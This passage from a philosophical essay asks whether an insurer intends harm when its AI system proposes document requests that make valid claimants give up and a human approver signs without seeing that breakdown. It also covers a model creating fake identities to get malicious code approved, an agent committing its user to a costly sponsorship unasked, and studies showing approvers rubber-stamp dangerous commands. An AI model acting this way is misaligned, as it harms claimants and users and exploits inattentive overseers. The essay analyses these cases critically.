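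The insurer's later conduct would be further evidence of whether it had adopted the system's aim. Suppose the phone line cut the savings to $2 million, the system responded by proposing more complicated forms, and the approver signed again. Despite the approver's good intentions, the insurer would be correcting for the drop in abandoned claims, as we would expect of an organization with that aim. If the approver instead asked why the savings had fallen, saw the breakdown and cancelled the requests, the system's aim would have shaped one decision without governing the insurer's conduct.

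### The cat's paw

American employment law has a doctrine, called "cat's paw", for decision-makers who unwittingly serve someone else's purpose. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them and leaves the cat with burnt paws. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. By his account of the disputed facts, his supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his military duties, wanted to get rid of him, and gave him a warning for breaking a rule that did not exist. Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, later reported Staub for violating the warning. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, had nothing against reservists. She relied on the report, reviewed his file and fired him. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeal court overturned the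 verdict because Buck had not relied blindly on the supervisors.

The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeal court. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to military service, does something intended to get an employee punished or fired, and that act is a proximate cause of the result, meaning one that is not too remote from it. Neither the decision-maker's own judgment nor an independent investigation automatically breaks the connection.

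The Court required the supervisors themselves to have intended the firing, not merely to have made reports that foreseeably led to it. It did not simply add Mulally's hostility to Buck's decision. The Court thought it "a considerable stretch" to say that discrimination motivates a firing whenever an unbiased manager relies on a biased report.

If we put the AI system in Mulally's place and the approver in Buck's, the parallel is close. The system aimed at the abandonment, its proposal brought the abandonment about, and the approver supplied a signature without sharing the aim. (There is no hostility in the claims case, but hostility was a requirement of the statute.)

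However, the doctrine does not show that the approver passes the purpose on to the organization. In *Staub*, the employer answers for the supervisors' purpose because they were already its agents, acting within the scope of their jobs. Without such a relationship, the argument fails. In a safety test that Fourie describes, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. If the maintainer had been fooled, nobody would conclude that the project intended to attack its users. So the critic still has to show that the AI is the insurer's agent, as Mulally was the hospital's.

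Justice Alito, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, looked for the motive in the mind of whoever actually made the decision. He thought that when an official merely rubber-stamps a recommendation, the employer has delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation. But an official does not delegate a decision just by believing what someone reports, just as a judge does not by believing a witness. On this view, the AI system decided for the insurer if the approver never read the proposal, but probably not if the approver considered it and was misled about the savings.

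A court victory for the critic also might not show that the AI's purpose became the organization's. The Court quoted a tort law definition under which people intend a consequence if they want it or believe it is substantially certain to follow. An approver who was sure that 1,000 people would give up might meet that definition whatever the AI's purpose was, even if the approver did not act in order to make them give up.

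### Extending the doctrine to algorithms

Courts are far from attributing software's purposes to its users, as the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring shows. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform of the software company Workday and received only rejections, often within minutes. Mobley sued Workday, and the judge let him argue that the company had acted as the employers' agent because its software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. But those claims concern disparate impact, meaning unequal effects that need not be intentional.

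The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Algorithm Needs a PIP* (2025), he may bring them again if he finds evidence that Workday itself intended to discriminate. The claims therefore depend on the company's purpose, and nobody has to decide whether the software had one.

*Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) comes closer to the cat's paw. In its example, a sexist customer gives every female delivery driver one star. If the delivery company's app automatically fires drivers with low ratings, the customer in effect has the power to fire them. Cunningham-Parmeter argues that the company should then be automatically liable, and that if the customer can only influence the company's decision, it should be liable when the biased ratings motivated that decision. The claims case reverses the roles, since an algorithm's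 purpose would have to reach the company through a human.

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) offers a way to fill this gap by proposing that a corporation should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if the corporation substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The insurer sets its system's target and keeps the $4 million, so it seems to qualify. Treating the system as an employee would not give it purposes, but Ward and colleagues' definition might. Someone who accepted both the proposal and the definition could apply *Staub* to the insurer almost unchanged.

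A more modest extension would rest on the insurer's carelessness. In a ruling quoted in Pospis Law's *Court Rejects “Cat’s Paw” Theory of Discrimination* (2025), the court accepts that an employer can be liable for negligently letting a biased low-level employee bring about a colleague's dismissal. The insurer let its system bring about the requests and showed the approver a screen without the breakdown. That may well be negligent, which would be a good reason to make the insurer pay, but an organization can negligently serve a purpose it doesn't have.

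### A tool's objective and its user's

The insurer could reply that its AI is a tool, and that people don't acquire their tools' objectives. If a navigation app secretly favors routes past petrol stations that pay its maker, a driver who follows it still only intends to get home. Hiring managers are often in a similar position. Brookings' *Assessing employer intent when AI hiring tools are biased* notes that many cannot modify the third-party algorithms they use, and treats this as a reason to look at the employer's own intent.

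This reply works well when the maker sets the objective. It is weaker in the claims case, because the insurer's managers set the $5 million target. The system supplied only the means, and the insurer has to explain why the target is its own but the means are not.

The insurer could say that adopting an end does not commit anyone to means they don't know about. That is true of the managers, who have never heard of the document requests. But the insurer may know more than any of its managers. If it counts as knowing what is in the system's breakdown, then it had a goal, knew that its proposal would reach that goal only if at least 750 valid claimants gave up, and went ahead. If a person did this, it would be strong evidence of an intention.

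One might object that this builds an intention out of pieces of different minds, since the goal comes from the managers, the knowledge from the system and the act from the approver. The Supreme Court noted that American courts disagree about combining one agent's state of mind with another's act. Suppose an actuary in another office had worked out the breakdown and told nobody. It would be silly to combine her knowledge with the approver's signature, because it played no part in the decision.

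The system used the managers' target and the forecast of abandoned claims to produce the requests that the approver signed. The target, forecast and requests were connected much as a person's goals, beliefs and actions are, so there is a serious case that the insurer intended the abandonment even though nobody who worked there did.

The approver's beliefs are the main obstacle to that conclusion. The insurer requires a signature so that a person can decide on its behalf, and this person accepted the requests as a way to stop fraud. If the system's reasons count regardless of what the approver thinks, the approver's judgment adds very little. The insurer's rules could settle the matter, for instance by stating that anyone who signs a proposal also adopts the analysis behind it. If the rules don't address this, it makes sense to look at how the insurer uses the analysis. If its managers build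 next year's budget on saving $4 million from valid claims that lapse, the calculation has become part of the insurer's planning, even if it never appeared on the approver's screen.

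## Whether the approver shares an intention with anyone

In the claims case, the managers set the target, the AI system supplied the means and the approver signed off. No single person intended valid claimants to give up. But people can do things together that none of them does alone, such as singing a duet, and perhaps they can intend things together too. A critic might say that the approver and the system jointly intended this outcome, or that several people who signed one after another did.

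### Bratman's conditions

People can coordinate without sharing an intention. Two strangers on a crowded sidewalk may adjust their steps to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out conditions that he thinks are enough to make the difference. Suppose two friends share an intention to travel together to Boston:

- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston. ("Travel together" here covers merely being on the same plane, so the definition does not assume what Bratman wants to explain.)
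- Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed, and that they respond to each other as they go.
- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only if the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is out in the open, so that each can learn it from the available evidence.

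The friends need not have the same reasons for going. One may want to visit a sister and the other to see a baseball game.

The condition about meshing plans is the hardest for the approver to meet. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, illustrates it with two people cooking dinner. One wants to deglaze the pan with water and the other with wine. The one who prefers wine secretly swaps the liquids, and the other pours in the wine, thinking it is water. Both intentionally helped to make dinner, but one of them had not planned to make it that way.

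The approver is like the cook who pours the wine. The approver signs to save money by catching fraud, so the phone line for honest claimants would help the approver's plan but defeat the system's plan. Both plans still include sending the document requests and saving $5 million, so perhaps the approver and the system share an intention to do those two things.

To share an intention with the approver, the system would have to intend to act by way of the approver's intention. On the functional test in the previous section, the system presumably aims to get a signature, because the requests cannot go out without one. But if a signature recorded accidentally by a software fault would serve the system just as well, then the approver's intention is not part of what it aims at, and the system is more like the traveler who uses the car trunk.

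Some of these failures are matters of degree. If the insurer put the breakdown on the screen and let the approver question the system and ask for changes, the approver's and the system's plans would be more likely to mesh, each could respond to the other, and more would be out in the open. Bratman requires only that the parties be able to find things out, so a link to the breakdown might be enough for openness even if the approver never opened it. The requirement that each keep the intention only if the other does is already roughly satisfied, because these requests stop if the approver refuses, and the approver has nothing to sign if the system withdraws them.

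It is less clear that a better screen could give the system an intention about what "we" will do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's conditions to people working with AI agents and concludes that the two sides only seem to share plans. Users treat an agent as a partner because it can break a goal into steps, adjust to feedback and keep track of a long task. Yao denies that current systems form intentions of this kind or take part in genuine common knowledge. If that is right, a better screen would not give them such an intention. But Yao supports the claim mainly by citing a 2004 paper, written long before such systems existed. Bratman also offers his conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a system that fails one of them might still share an intention in some other way.

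Even if a future system met every condition for sharing an intention, that would do little to help a critic show that the approver intended the outcome. Bratman builds a shared intention from what each party intends, so the approver and the system can share an intention that valid claims lapse only if the approver already intends that they lapse. An approver who has seen the breakdown and signs to reach the target does intend it, and has a plan that meshes with the system's. But the critic cannot use a shared intention to attribute that aim to an approver who was misinformed and did not have it.

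### Who settles what

Intending to do something settles the question of whether to do it. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, argues that this makes shared intention puzzling. If one person has settled what two people will do, the other seems to have nothing left to settle. A boss can decide what the boss and an employee will do together, but the intention is then the boss's alone.

Velleman's solution relies on conditional commitments, an idea he takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers "Then I will". Together, the two statements settle that both will walk, though neither person has settled it alone. Velleman thinks the exchange can be a single intention that belongs to both of them. He doubts that intentions have to be in anyone's head. On the view he adapts from John Searle, an intention is a representation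 that causes an action by representing itself as causing it, and a spoken or written statement could do that.

This makes Velleman's account unusually easy to extend to software. The system's proposal amounts to "I will send these requests if you agree", and the signature amounts to "Then go ahead". Perhaps the signed proposal is a written intention that belongs to both parties, but it would be an intention only to send the requests. The screen also shows a forecast that 1,000 people will give up, but stating the forecast does not make them give up. If someone deleted it just before the approver signed, the same requests would go out and the same people would give up.

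Bratman answers the puzzle differently, arguing that people can intend something that depends partly on others if they can confidently predict that the others will go along. Velleman accepts in a footnote that this refutes his original objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of someone who intends to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon, which is reasonable if the forecast is for sun. The fact that the abandonment was up to the claimants therefore doesn't show that the approver didn't intend it. With a forecast of 1,000, an approver could have intended the abandonment, though the approver in the example did not.

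An approver with a real veto settles whether the proposal goes ahead, but the system has already settled what is in it. Similarly, a publisher who can only accept or reject a finished novel decides whether it comes out, but not what happens in it. The veto makes the approver responsible for going ahead and puts them in a position to intend that the requests go out. It does not determine what they hope to achieve by sending them. If the managers would replace any approver who refused, the approver settles very little and may intend only to sign the form.

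Yao discusses a case in which the human had no chance to veto the means an AI agent chose. According to a *New York Times* report that Yao cites, Sebastian Heyneman asked the agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. For Yao, it matters whether the sponsorship was part of a plan about the means that Heyneman and the agent shared, or a route "never presented for human uptake".

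The claims case falls between these. The approver's screen showed the requests and the abandonment, but not that meeting the target depended on the abandonment. Yao proposes that an agent describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. The insurer already has a step like that, but to show the approver the actual plan, the description would also have to identify which expected effects are means of meeting the target.

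### Gilbert, Kutz and Shapiro

Gilbert rejects Bratman's starting point. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she holds that people share an intention when, and only when, they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". A joint commitment takes effect once everyone has expressed readiness for it. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she argues that people who act together have obligations to one another, and that each needs the others' agreement to leave early. If Jack and Sue are walking together and he goes too fast for her to keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him.

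Suppose the approver signs the proposal in the evening and cancels it the next morning. The managers might be entitled to complain, but few people would think that the approver had broken an obligation to the AI system or needed its agreement to withdraw. On Gilbert's account, then, the approver and the system lack the mutual obligations that a shared intention requires. Putting more information on the screen would not create them, at least unless AI systems can be owed things.

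Christopher Kutz requires much less. On his account, someone who acts with others needs only a "participatory intention", an intention to contribute to what the group does. The approver certainly intends to contribute by reviewing and signing proposals. If the system has intentions at all, it could well intend to supply them. This pairing comes closest to meeting Kutz's condition, but meeting it does little to show that the two share an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who intends to do their part in a walk, by keeping to a certain pace, while planning to trip their companion. Requiring that the "part" be a part in a *shared* activity would exclude this case, but it would also assume the notion Kutz is trying to explain. The approver can likewise do their part without adopting, or even knowing, the system's goal.

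Shapiro thinks even Kutz requires too much. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he tells them, and has Baker scrape the old paint off his house while Charlie puts on a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says it makes no difference to him, because he will get his money anyway. Baker evidently intends only to scrape off the old paint. He does not intend that the two of them paint the house, or even to contribute to painting it. But Shapiro says that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, they have intentionally painted the house together.

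They share a plan. Abel designed it so that they would paint the house by following it. Each accepts the plan, which means doing his own part and letting the other do his. Shapiro adds that participants must resolve their conflicts peacefully and openly, and that all of this must be common knowledge. Salomone-Sehr, in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, also rejects the idea that acting together always requires a shared intention.

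Shapiro's account best supports the claim that the approver and the system introduced the document requests together. The insurer designed a procedure in which the system drafts and the approver signs, and neither has to care about the other's success. A program can at least imitate well how someone follows their own part of a plan and leaves the rest to others, even if one doubts that software can accept a plan.

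However, Shapiro reaches this result by dropping the requirement of a shared intention. Baker intentionally helped to paint the house, but this does not show that he was aiming at a painted house. Shapiro also says that a shared plan does not cover details the participants have not accepted, and that they must be able to discover the parts that concern them. The approver accepted the requests, but did not accept the use of abandoned claims to reach the target and could not have discovered it from the screen. The plan they share therefore includes sending the letters but not wearing people down.

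### Three people who sign in turn

Suppose the insurer requires three human signatures. The claims manager checks that the new forms are clear and assumes that the finance officer will check where the savings come from. The finance officer checks the total and leaves the source of the savings to the lawyer. The lawyer checks that the requests are legal and assumes that the claims manager has already checked the source of the savings. All three sign without anyone having asked for the breakdown of the savings.

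These are people, so they can certainly share intentions, and they may well share an intention to get proposals through the approval process. But they do not share an intention to check the source of the savings, even though each believes that somebody is doing it. The claims manager plans on the finance officer doing the check, and the finance officer plans to leave it to the lawyer, so their plans do not mesh. The three would also be surprised to learn what the others were assuming. They barely respond to one another, since each sees only that the previous person has signed. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation", and Shapiro compares it to a duet in which the singers time their entries by their watches instead of listening to each other.

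All of these failures are matters of degree, and a ten-minute meeting could fix them. After meeting, the three might cancel the requests rather than jointly intend that claimants give up.

Each of the three can stop the proposal by refusing to sign. Only the lawyer, who signs last, can settle that it goes ahead, though the other two may be able to predict that it will. Each of them, however, thinks the proposal will be checked without them. Shapiro describes three people planning a party, each of whom is happy to go ahead as long as one other person helps. Since each knows that the party does not depend on him, none of them seems able to settle, or intend, that the three of them throw it. (Bratman could reply that a party given by only two of them would be a different joint activity. Shapiro thinks this may work for small groups but not for large organizations, where most people do not know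 who the others are.) Similarly, each signer can have full power to stop the proposal while none of them thinks it is up to them whether anyone examines it.

On Gilbert's account, a lot depends on what the three have said to one another. If they had agreed that the finance officer would look into the savings, the others would be entitled to rebuke the officer for not doing it. Because they made no such agreement, none of them has a clear right to complain, though each can say to another "I thought you were checking that".

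The approvers might also have agreed to check a proposal without intending to do it. In *Two faces of our idea of acting together*, Bratman considers two people who agree to walk to the bank although each secretly intends not to keep walking. He thinks their agreement may create obligations, but that they share no intention to walk there because neither intends that they get there. Gilbert could say that they do share one, because for her a shared intention depends on the joint commitment and not on what each person intends. An insurer's records may therefore show that three people agreed to examine a proposal without showing that any of them intended to examine it.

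The three people easily meet Kutz's condition, because each intends to do their part in approving proposals. On Shapiro's account, they have also approved this one together, even if they have never met, though he would prefer to say that they "participated" in approving it. It would be odd, for example, to say that a bookkeeper in Omaha and a telephone line installer in Los Angeles work together just because they both work for AT&T.

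Adding signatures does not bring anyone closer to intending that claimants give up, at least if shared intentions consist of individual ones. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) describes a plural subject strategy that could help the critic. On this strategy, one mental state can have several subjects in the same sense that siblings share a parent, so a group might intend something that no member intends separately. But Gilbert and Velleman, whose accounts are the closest to this idea here, still require the members to express their willingness to do the thing in question. None of the three people involved has expressed any willingness to make claimants give up.

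### An intention of the institution

The insurer might have an intention even if its staff do not share one. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child from the water. They act together, but nothing about how they are organized determines what they would do in another emergency, so they are not a group agent. An insurer is closer to the opposite case, because it has procedures for new situations but most of its staff have no view about any particular savings measure.

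In a 2022 book, Bratman offers an account of how such procedures can produce intentions. Brown (2025) explains in *Bratman on institutional agency* that the account depends on what Bratman calls a social procedural rule, a regular way of resolving questions that people also treat as a standard, so that they criticize anyone who departs from it. On this account, an institution intends an action if the outcome of the procedure favors it and that outcome goes on to shape what people in the institution think and do.

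Bratman uses shared intention to explain why people treat the rule as a standard, but he doesn't require everyone to share that intention. In a review of the book, Roth (2023) describes a "kernel" of people who share an intention or policy of following the rule, and a "penumbra" of others who conform for reasons of their own, such as convenience. On Ludwig's proxy account, by contrast, every member is an agent of whatever the institution does.

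Bratman's example is a medical supply company that decides to send supplies to a certain country. Some people at the company want to reduce suffering, while others want to keep promises to donors or support the local government. The company can intend to send the supplies without settling on one of these reasons or having any reason of its own. This differs greatly from French's original account, on which a corporation acts intentionally only if its policies give it a reason.

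A rule under which the AI proposes decisions and a human signs them seems to qualify on Bratman's account. Suppose the insurer regularly follows this rule, and its managers and approvers would object if someone sent document requests without a signature. The managers and approvers, who share the policy, are then the kernel. The AI does not have to share it, since many people governed by an institution's rules don't share the policy behind them, and Bratman's account does not obviously require a human to carry out every step. When the approver signs, the procedure yields a decision to send the requests, and the claims department begins sending them. On this account, the insurer intends to send them.

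Whether the insurer also intends the abandonment depends on what the procedure produced. Bratman allows the result to include a further aim. For example, the medical company might decide to send supplies *in order to reduce suffering*, and it would then have to adjust its activity to serve that aim. If the approver signs a proposal to send document requests in order to save $5 million, the insurer has that aim too. If the approver signs a page stating that valid claims will lapse so that the insurer can reach its target, the lapse may be part of the insurer's aim. If the page only forecasts that 1,000 people will give up, signing it does not make their giving up an aim of the insurer.

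Bratman also limits how far members can disagree about means and relevant facts, if the disagreement affects how the institution works and nothing compensates for it. The finance staff might, for example, have built next year's budget on the breakdown while the approver still thinks the savings come from fraud. If someone then suggested the phone line, the approver would welcome it and the finance staff would object. It is doubtful that the insurer has a settled intention about the abandonment until it has some way of resolving this disagreement.

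Brown argues that an aim included in a decision is a poor guide to why an institution acts. She imagines two companies that adopt the same green policy without stating a purpose. One has a record of accepting lower returns to help the environment, and the other always puts profit first. It seems that only the first acts for the environment's sake, although their procedures produced the same decision. A stated aim can also mislead. An oil company that cares only about profit might resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta, with the stated aim of protecting birds, because this will attract environmentally minded investors. It may even make sure that the birds benefit, in case the investors check.

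An insurer could likewise write "fraud prevention" on every approval form while choosing its measures because they discourage valid claims. Brown's objection seems right for such an insurer, so neither the wording of a signed proposal nor the insurer's published principles can establish what it was aiming at.

Brown suggests that philosophers should try attributing plans directly to institutions instead of constructing them from individuals' plans, but she does not develop that alternative in the article.

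### Supporting a procedure and intending its results

The critic might also connect the staff to the abandonment by arguing that anyone who intends the approval procedure intends what they know it will produce. The managers and approvers share an intention to run that procedure. They know that a procedure for cutting costs on claims will sometimes hurt people with valid claims, and in this case the approver even had a figure for this.

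For comparison, people who support trial by jury know that juries will sometimes convict innocent defendants, and they may have a fair idea of how often. They share an intention that juries decide cases, but they do not intend that innocent people go to prison, because their plan would work perfectly if no jury ever made a mistake.

Bratman's requirements on planning explain why. If the insurer's staff share an intention to run the approval procedure, they have to keep the system working, find cover for an approver who is ill, and send out whatever the approver signs. They do not have to make sure anyone gives up a claim. They could introduce the phone line without contradicting that intention, because the procedure would run just as well with it.

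The case would be different if everyone who shared the intention to reach the $5 million target had seen the breakdown and no other savings were available. They would then need the abandonment to reach the target, as a single approver who signs for that purpose does. They would share an intention to reach a result by known means, which is much more than an intention to follow a procedure.

The staff, like the approver, may still have contributed intentionally to the abandonment without intending it. Pettit thinks a group agent needs its members to go along with it intentionally, but that it can be enough for them to foresee that they are contributing to what the group does. For example, an employee who needs the job may help run the insurer's procedure while foreseeing that some honest claimants will lose their money and wishing they would not.

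## Approval given with little or no attention

Most of the approvers discussed so far knew that 1,000 people with valid claims would give up. An approver with sixty proposals in the queue and a green indicator beside each one doesn't know even that. But this approver still clicks "approve" deliberately each time, and so must intend something.

### The content of an unread approval

The approver probably intends that whatever the system has proposed should go ahead. Similarly, someone who signs a blank check intends the payee to receive whatever amount the payee writes in, which is different from intending the payee to receive $9,000. The friends in Ludwig's squid example are in the same position. The approver has no intention about document requests in particular, and is even further from intending that people give up because of them.

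Even this general intention has limits. If one of the sixty were a proposal to stop paying claims altogether, the approver could honestly say they never meant to approve anything like that, because they assumed the queue held ordinary proposals. Their idea of an ordinary proposal depends on what they have seen before. An approver who has read hundreds of earlier proposals, many of which wore claimants down, has a better idea of what they are letting through than someone in their first week, even if neither reads today's.

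Some approvers intend less than this and only want an empty queue. They may click "approve" rather than "reject" just because rejecting a proposal means typing a reason. For them, the proposals taking effect is itself a side effect. If a software fault deleted all sixty proposals and left the queue empty, they would still have what they wanted, while an approver who wanted the proposals to take effect would not.

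Another approver might intend more, signing a decision unread because they know the system usually meets its targets by wearing people down and they want it to do so. A landlord who pays a gang to frighten tenants out of a building intends the tenants to leave, whatever methods the gang picks. Similarly, this approver intends valid claimants to give up, even without knowing how many will or why. Signing unread is therefore good evidence that an approver didn't intend the outcome, but it isn't conclusive.

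Not reading a proposal can take the approver further from intending the abandonment while making it easier to argue that the insurer intended it. An approver who reads nothing has no belief about where the savings come from, and so no belief that conflicts with treating the AI system's purpose as the insurer's. The insurer could reply that even an inattentive approver assumes that proposals are proper, but that assumption did very little to shape the decision.

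### Knowing, half knowing and not wanting to know

If someone never saw the forecast, a critic can't say they knew these 1,000 people would lose money, but that person may have foreseen outcomes of this *kind*.

Suppose that one proposal in sixty, at random, costs honest claimants money, and that the approver knows this from experience. Any particular proposal has a less than 2% chance of doing so. But an approver who signs sixty a day without reading them has about a 64% chance of approving at least one harmful proposal each day, and a more than 99% chance over a five-day week. The approver can be almost certain that the habit of not reading will hurt someone without expecting harm from any one signature.

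The critic can then accuse the approver only of knowingly keeping up a habit that was bound to cost some honest people money, not of knowingly approving these 1,000 people's loss. On Duff's account, the approver probably runs the risk intentionally, because the risk gave them a reason to read the proposals. They still don't intend the harm, because the habit would save them just as much time if every proposal were harmless.

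Avoiding knowledge on purpose is different from inattention. Suppose the approver notices an attachment called "Expected claimant drop-out" and decides not to open it. If they are just in a hurry, this is ordinary inattention. But if they are afraid of reading something that would oblige them to refuse, or want to be able to say later that they didn't know, they intend to stay ignorant.

Someone can intend not to know about a harm without intending the harm. They may be afraid to look and sincerely hope there is no harm to find. But their avoidance suggests that they are willing to let the proposal go ahead even if it hurts people, which is a kind of toleration.

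The approver's position can be worse if they suspect how the plan works. They might badly need the $5 million, suspect that only abandoned claims could produce it, and leave the attachment closed because confirmation would force them to refuse. People can act to bring about a result they are unsure of, as Bratman's video game player does when he aims at targets he will probably miss. If a colleague offered the phone line for honest claimants, this approver would look for an excuse to turn it down. They seem to be relying on the abandonment, and their uncertainty doesn't prevent them from intending it.

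American law sometimes treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that people are willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough, so an approver who just clicks through the queue would not be willfully blind.

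The doctrine also allows a court to attribute only knowledge to the approver, not intent. If a court treated the approver who didn't open the attachment as knowing about the 1,000 claimants, they would be in the same position as someone who had read the forecast, for whom the abandonment can still be a side effect.

Organizations can deliberately withhold information from their approvers. Suppose the insurer's managers removed the breakdown from the screen because approvers who saw it kept refusing to sign. Those managers would know where the savings came from and would have acted to preserve them. The approver's innocent ignorance would then be fairly good evidence of what the managers intended.

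### How closely people review

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, by default asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too.

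In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did nothing. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

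Anthropic published these results to justify letting the automated check replace most permission requests. The testers were also not working on their own code, which may matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, and four that did not. All four that did not find it gave experts tasks that suited their expertise, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced claims manager might well do better than Anthropic's testers. But the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end, so the lack of a stake doesn't easily explain why they got worse.

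Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. They may pay more attention when they see a description of what the system will do than when they see one command after another. An insurer that wants its approvers to think might therefore show them similar descriptions.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A user who writes such a broad rule puts in writing, in advance, the general intention behind an unread approval. Writing the rule is more candid than repeatedly clicking "approve", because nobody could mistake it for a review of each command.

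But attention does not guarantee understanding. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables. The figures for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, and there were errors in the figures for four of the other seven.

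Participants judged about two thirds of those seven figures correctly. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

Beck and colleagues think most participants were making an effort. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and offering the top 10% a bonus made no meaningful difference. If so, they made many of their mistakes despite reading what they approved. An approver at the insurer could likewise study the proposal for ten minutes and miss that the target depends on abandoned claims, because noticing this takes reasoning as well as reading. That approver and one who signs after one second may be equally ignorant of how the plan works, though we would blame them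 very differently.

The experiment also supports the suspicion that people sometimes approve things to avoid work. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants did, but their overall accuracy was no worse because they also rejected fewer correct ones. People with a low opinion of AI were better at catching its errors, but seeing three wrong figures at the start made hardly any difference to how people treated the rest.

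### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the American health insurer Cigna. A system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment claimed. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system flagged the claim and a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

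Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors deny claims without examining them. According to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company also maintains that PXDX "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". A list of approved pairings is much simpler than the system in the claims case, but a doctor who signs a batch unread intends the same thing with either one.

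If the report is right, a doctor who signed a batch intended Cigna to deny whatever claims the system had flagged. That intention is more specific than the one held by the approver with sixty mixed proposals, because the doctor knew that every item was a denial. But a doctor who had not opened the files had no view on whether any particular patient was entitled to payment.

The people who designed the list had thought about its effects in more detail. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, its officials estimated that it would turn down over 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience". The denials were how Cigna would save the money, so the officials plainly intended them.

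It is harder to tell whether anyone intended to deny *valid* claims. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But in one document, the company predicted that only 5% of patients would appeal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PXDX, said it could make economic sense for an insurer to deny everything and see who appealed. Still, Cigna may have predicted few appeals without counting on patients with valid claims to give up. A critic would need to show that it was counting on this, for example by finding that it had resisted making appeals easier.

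Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its PXDX system kept this promise. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California statute also allows only qualified health professionals to deny requests as medically unnecessary, and Drozd thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even be overseeing the algorithm.

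At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. He found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PXDX, because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used the system on their claims and those plaintiffs had offered none in reply. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

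According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained in the case by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

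Drozd's ruling is compatible with French's and Ludwig's accounts of how a signature becomes an organization's act, because a doctor's authorized click can make a denial Cigna's act without making it the doctor's decision.

### Real and token human involvement

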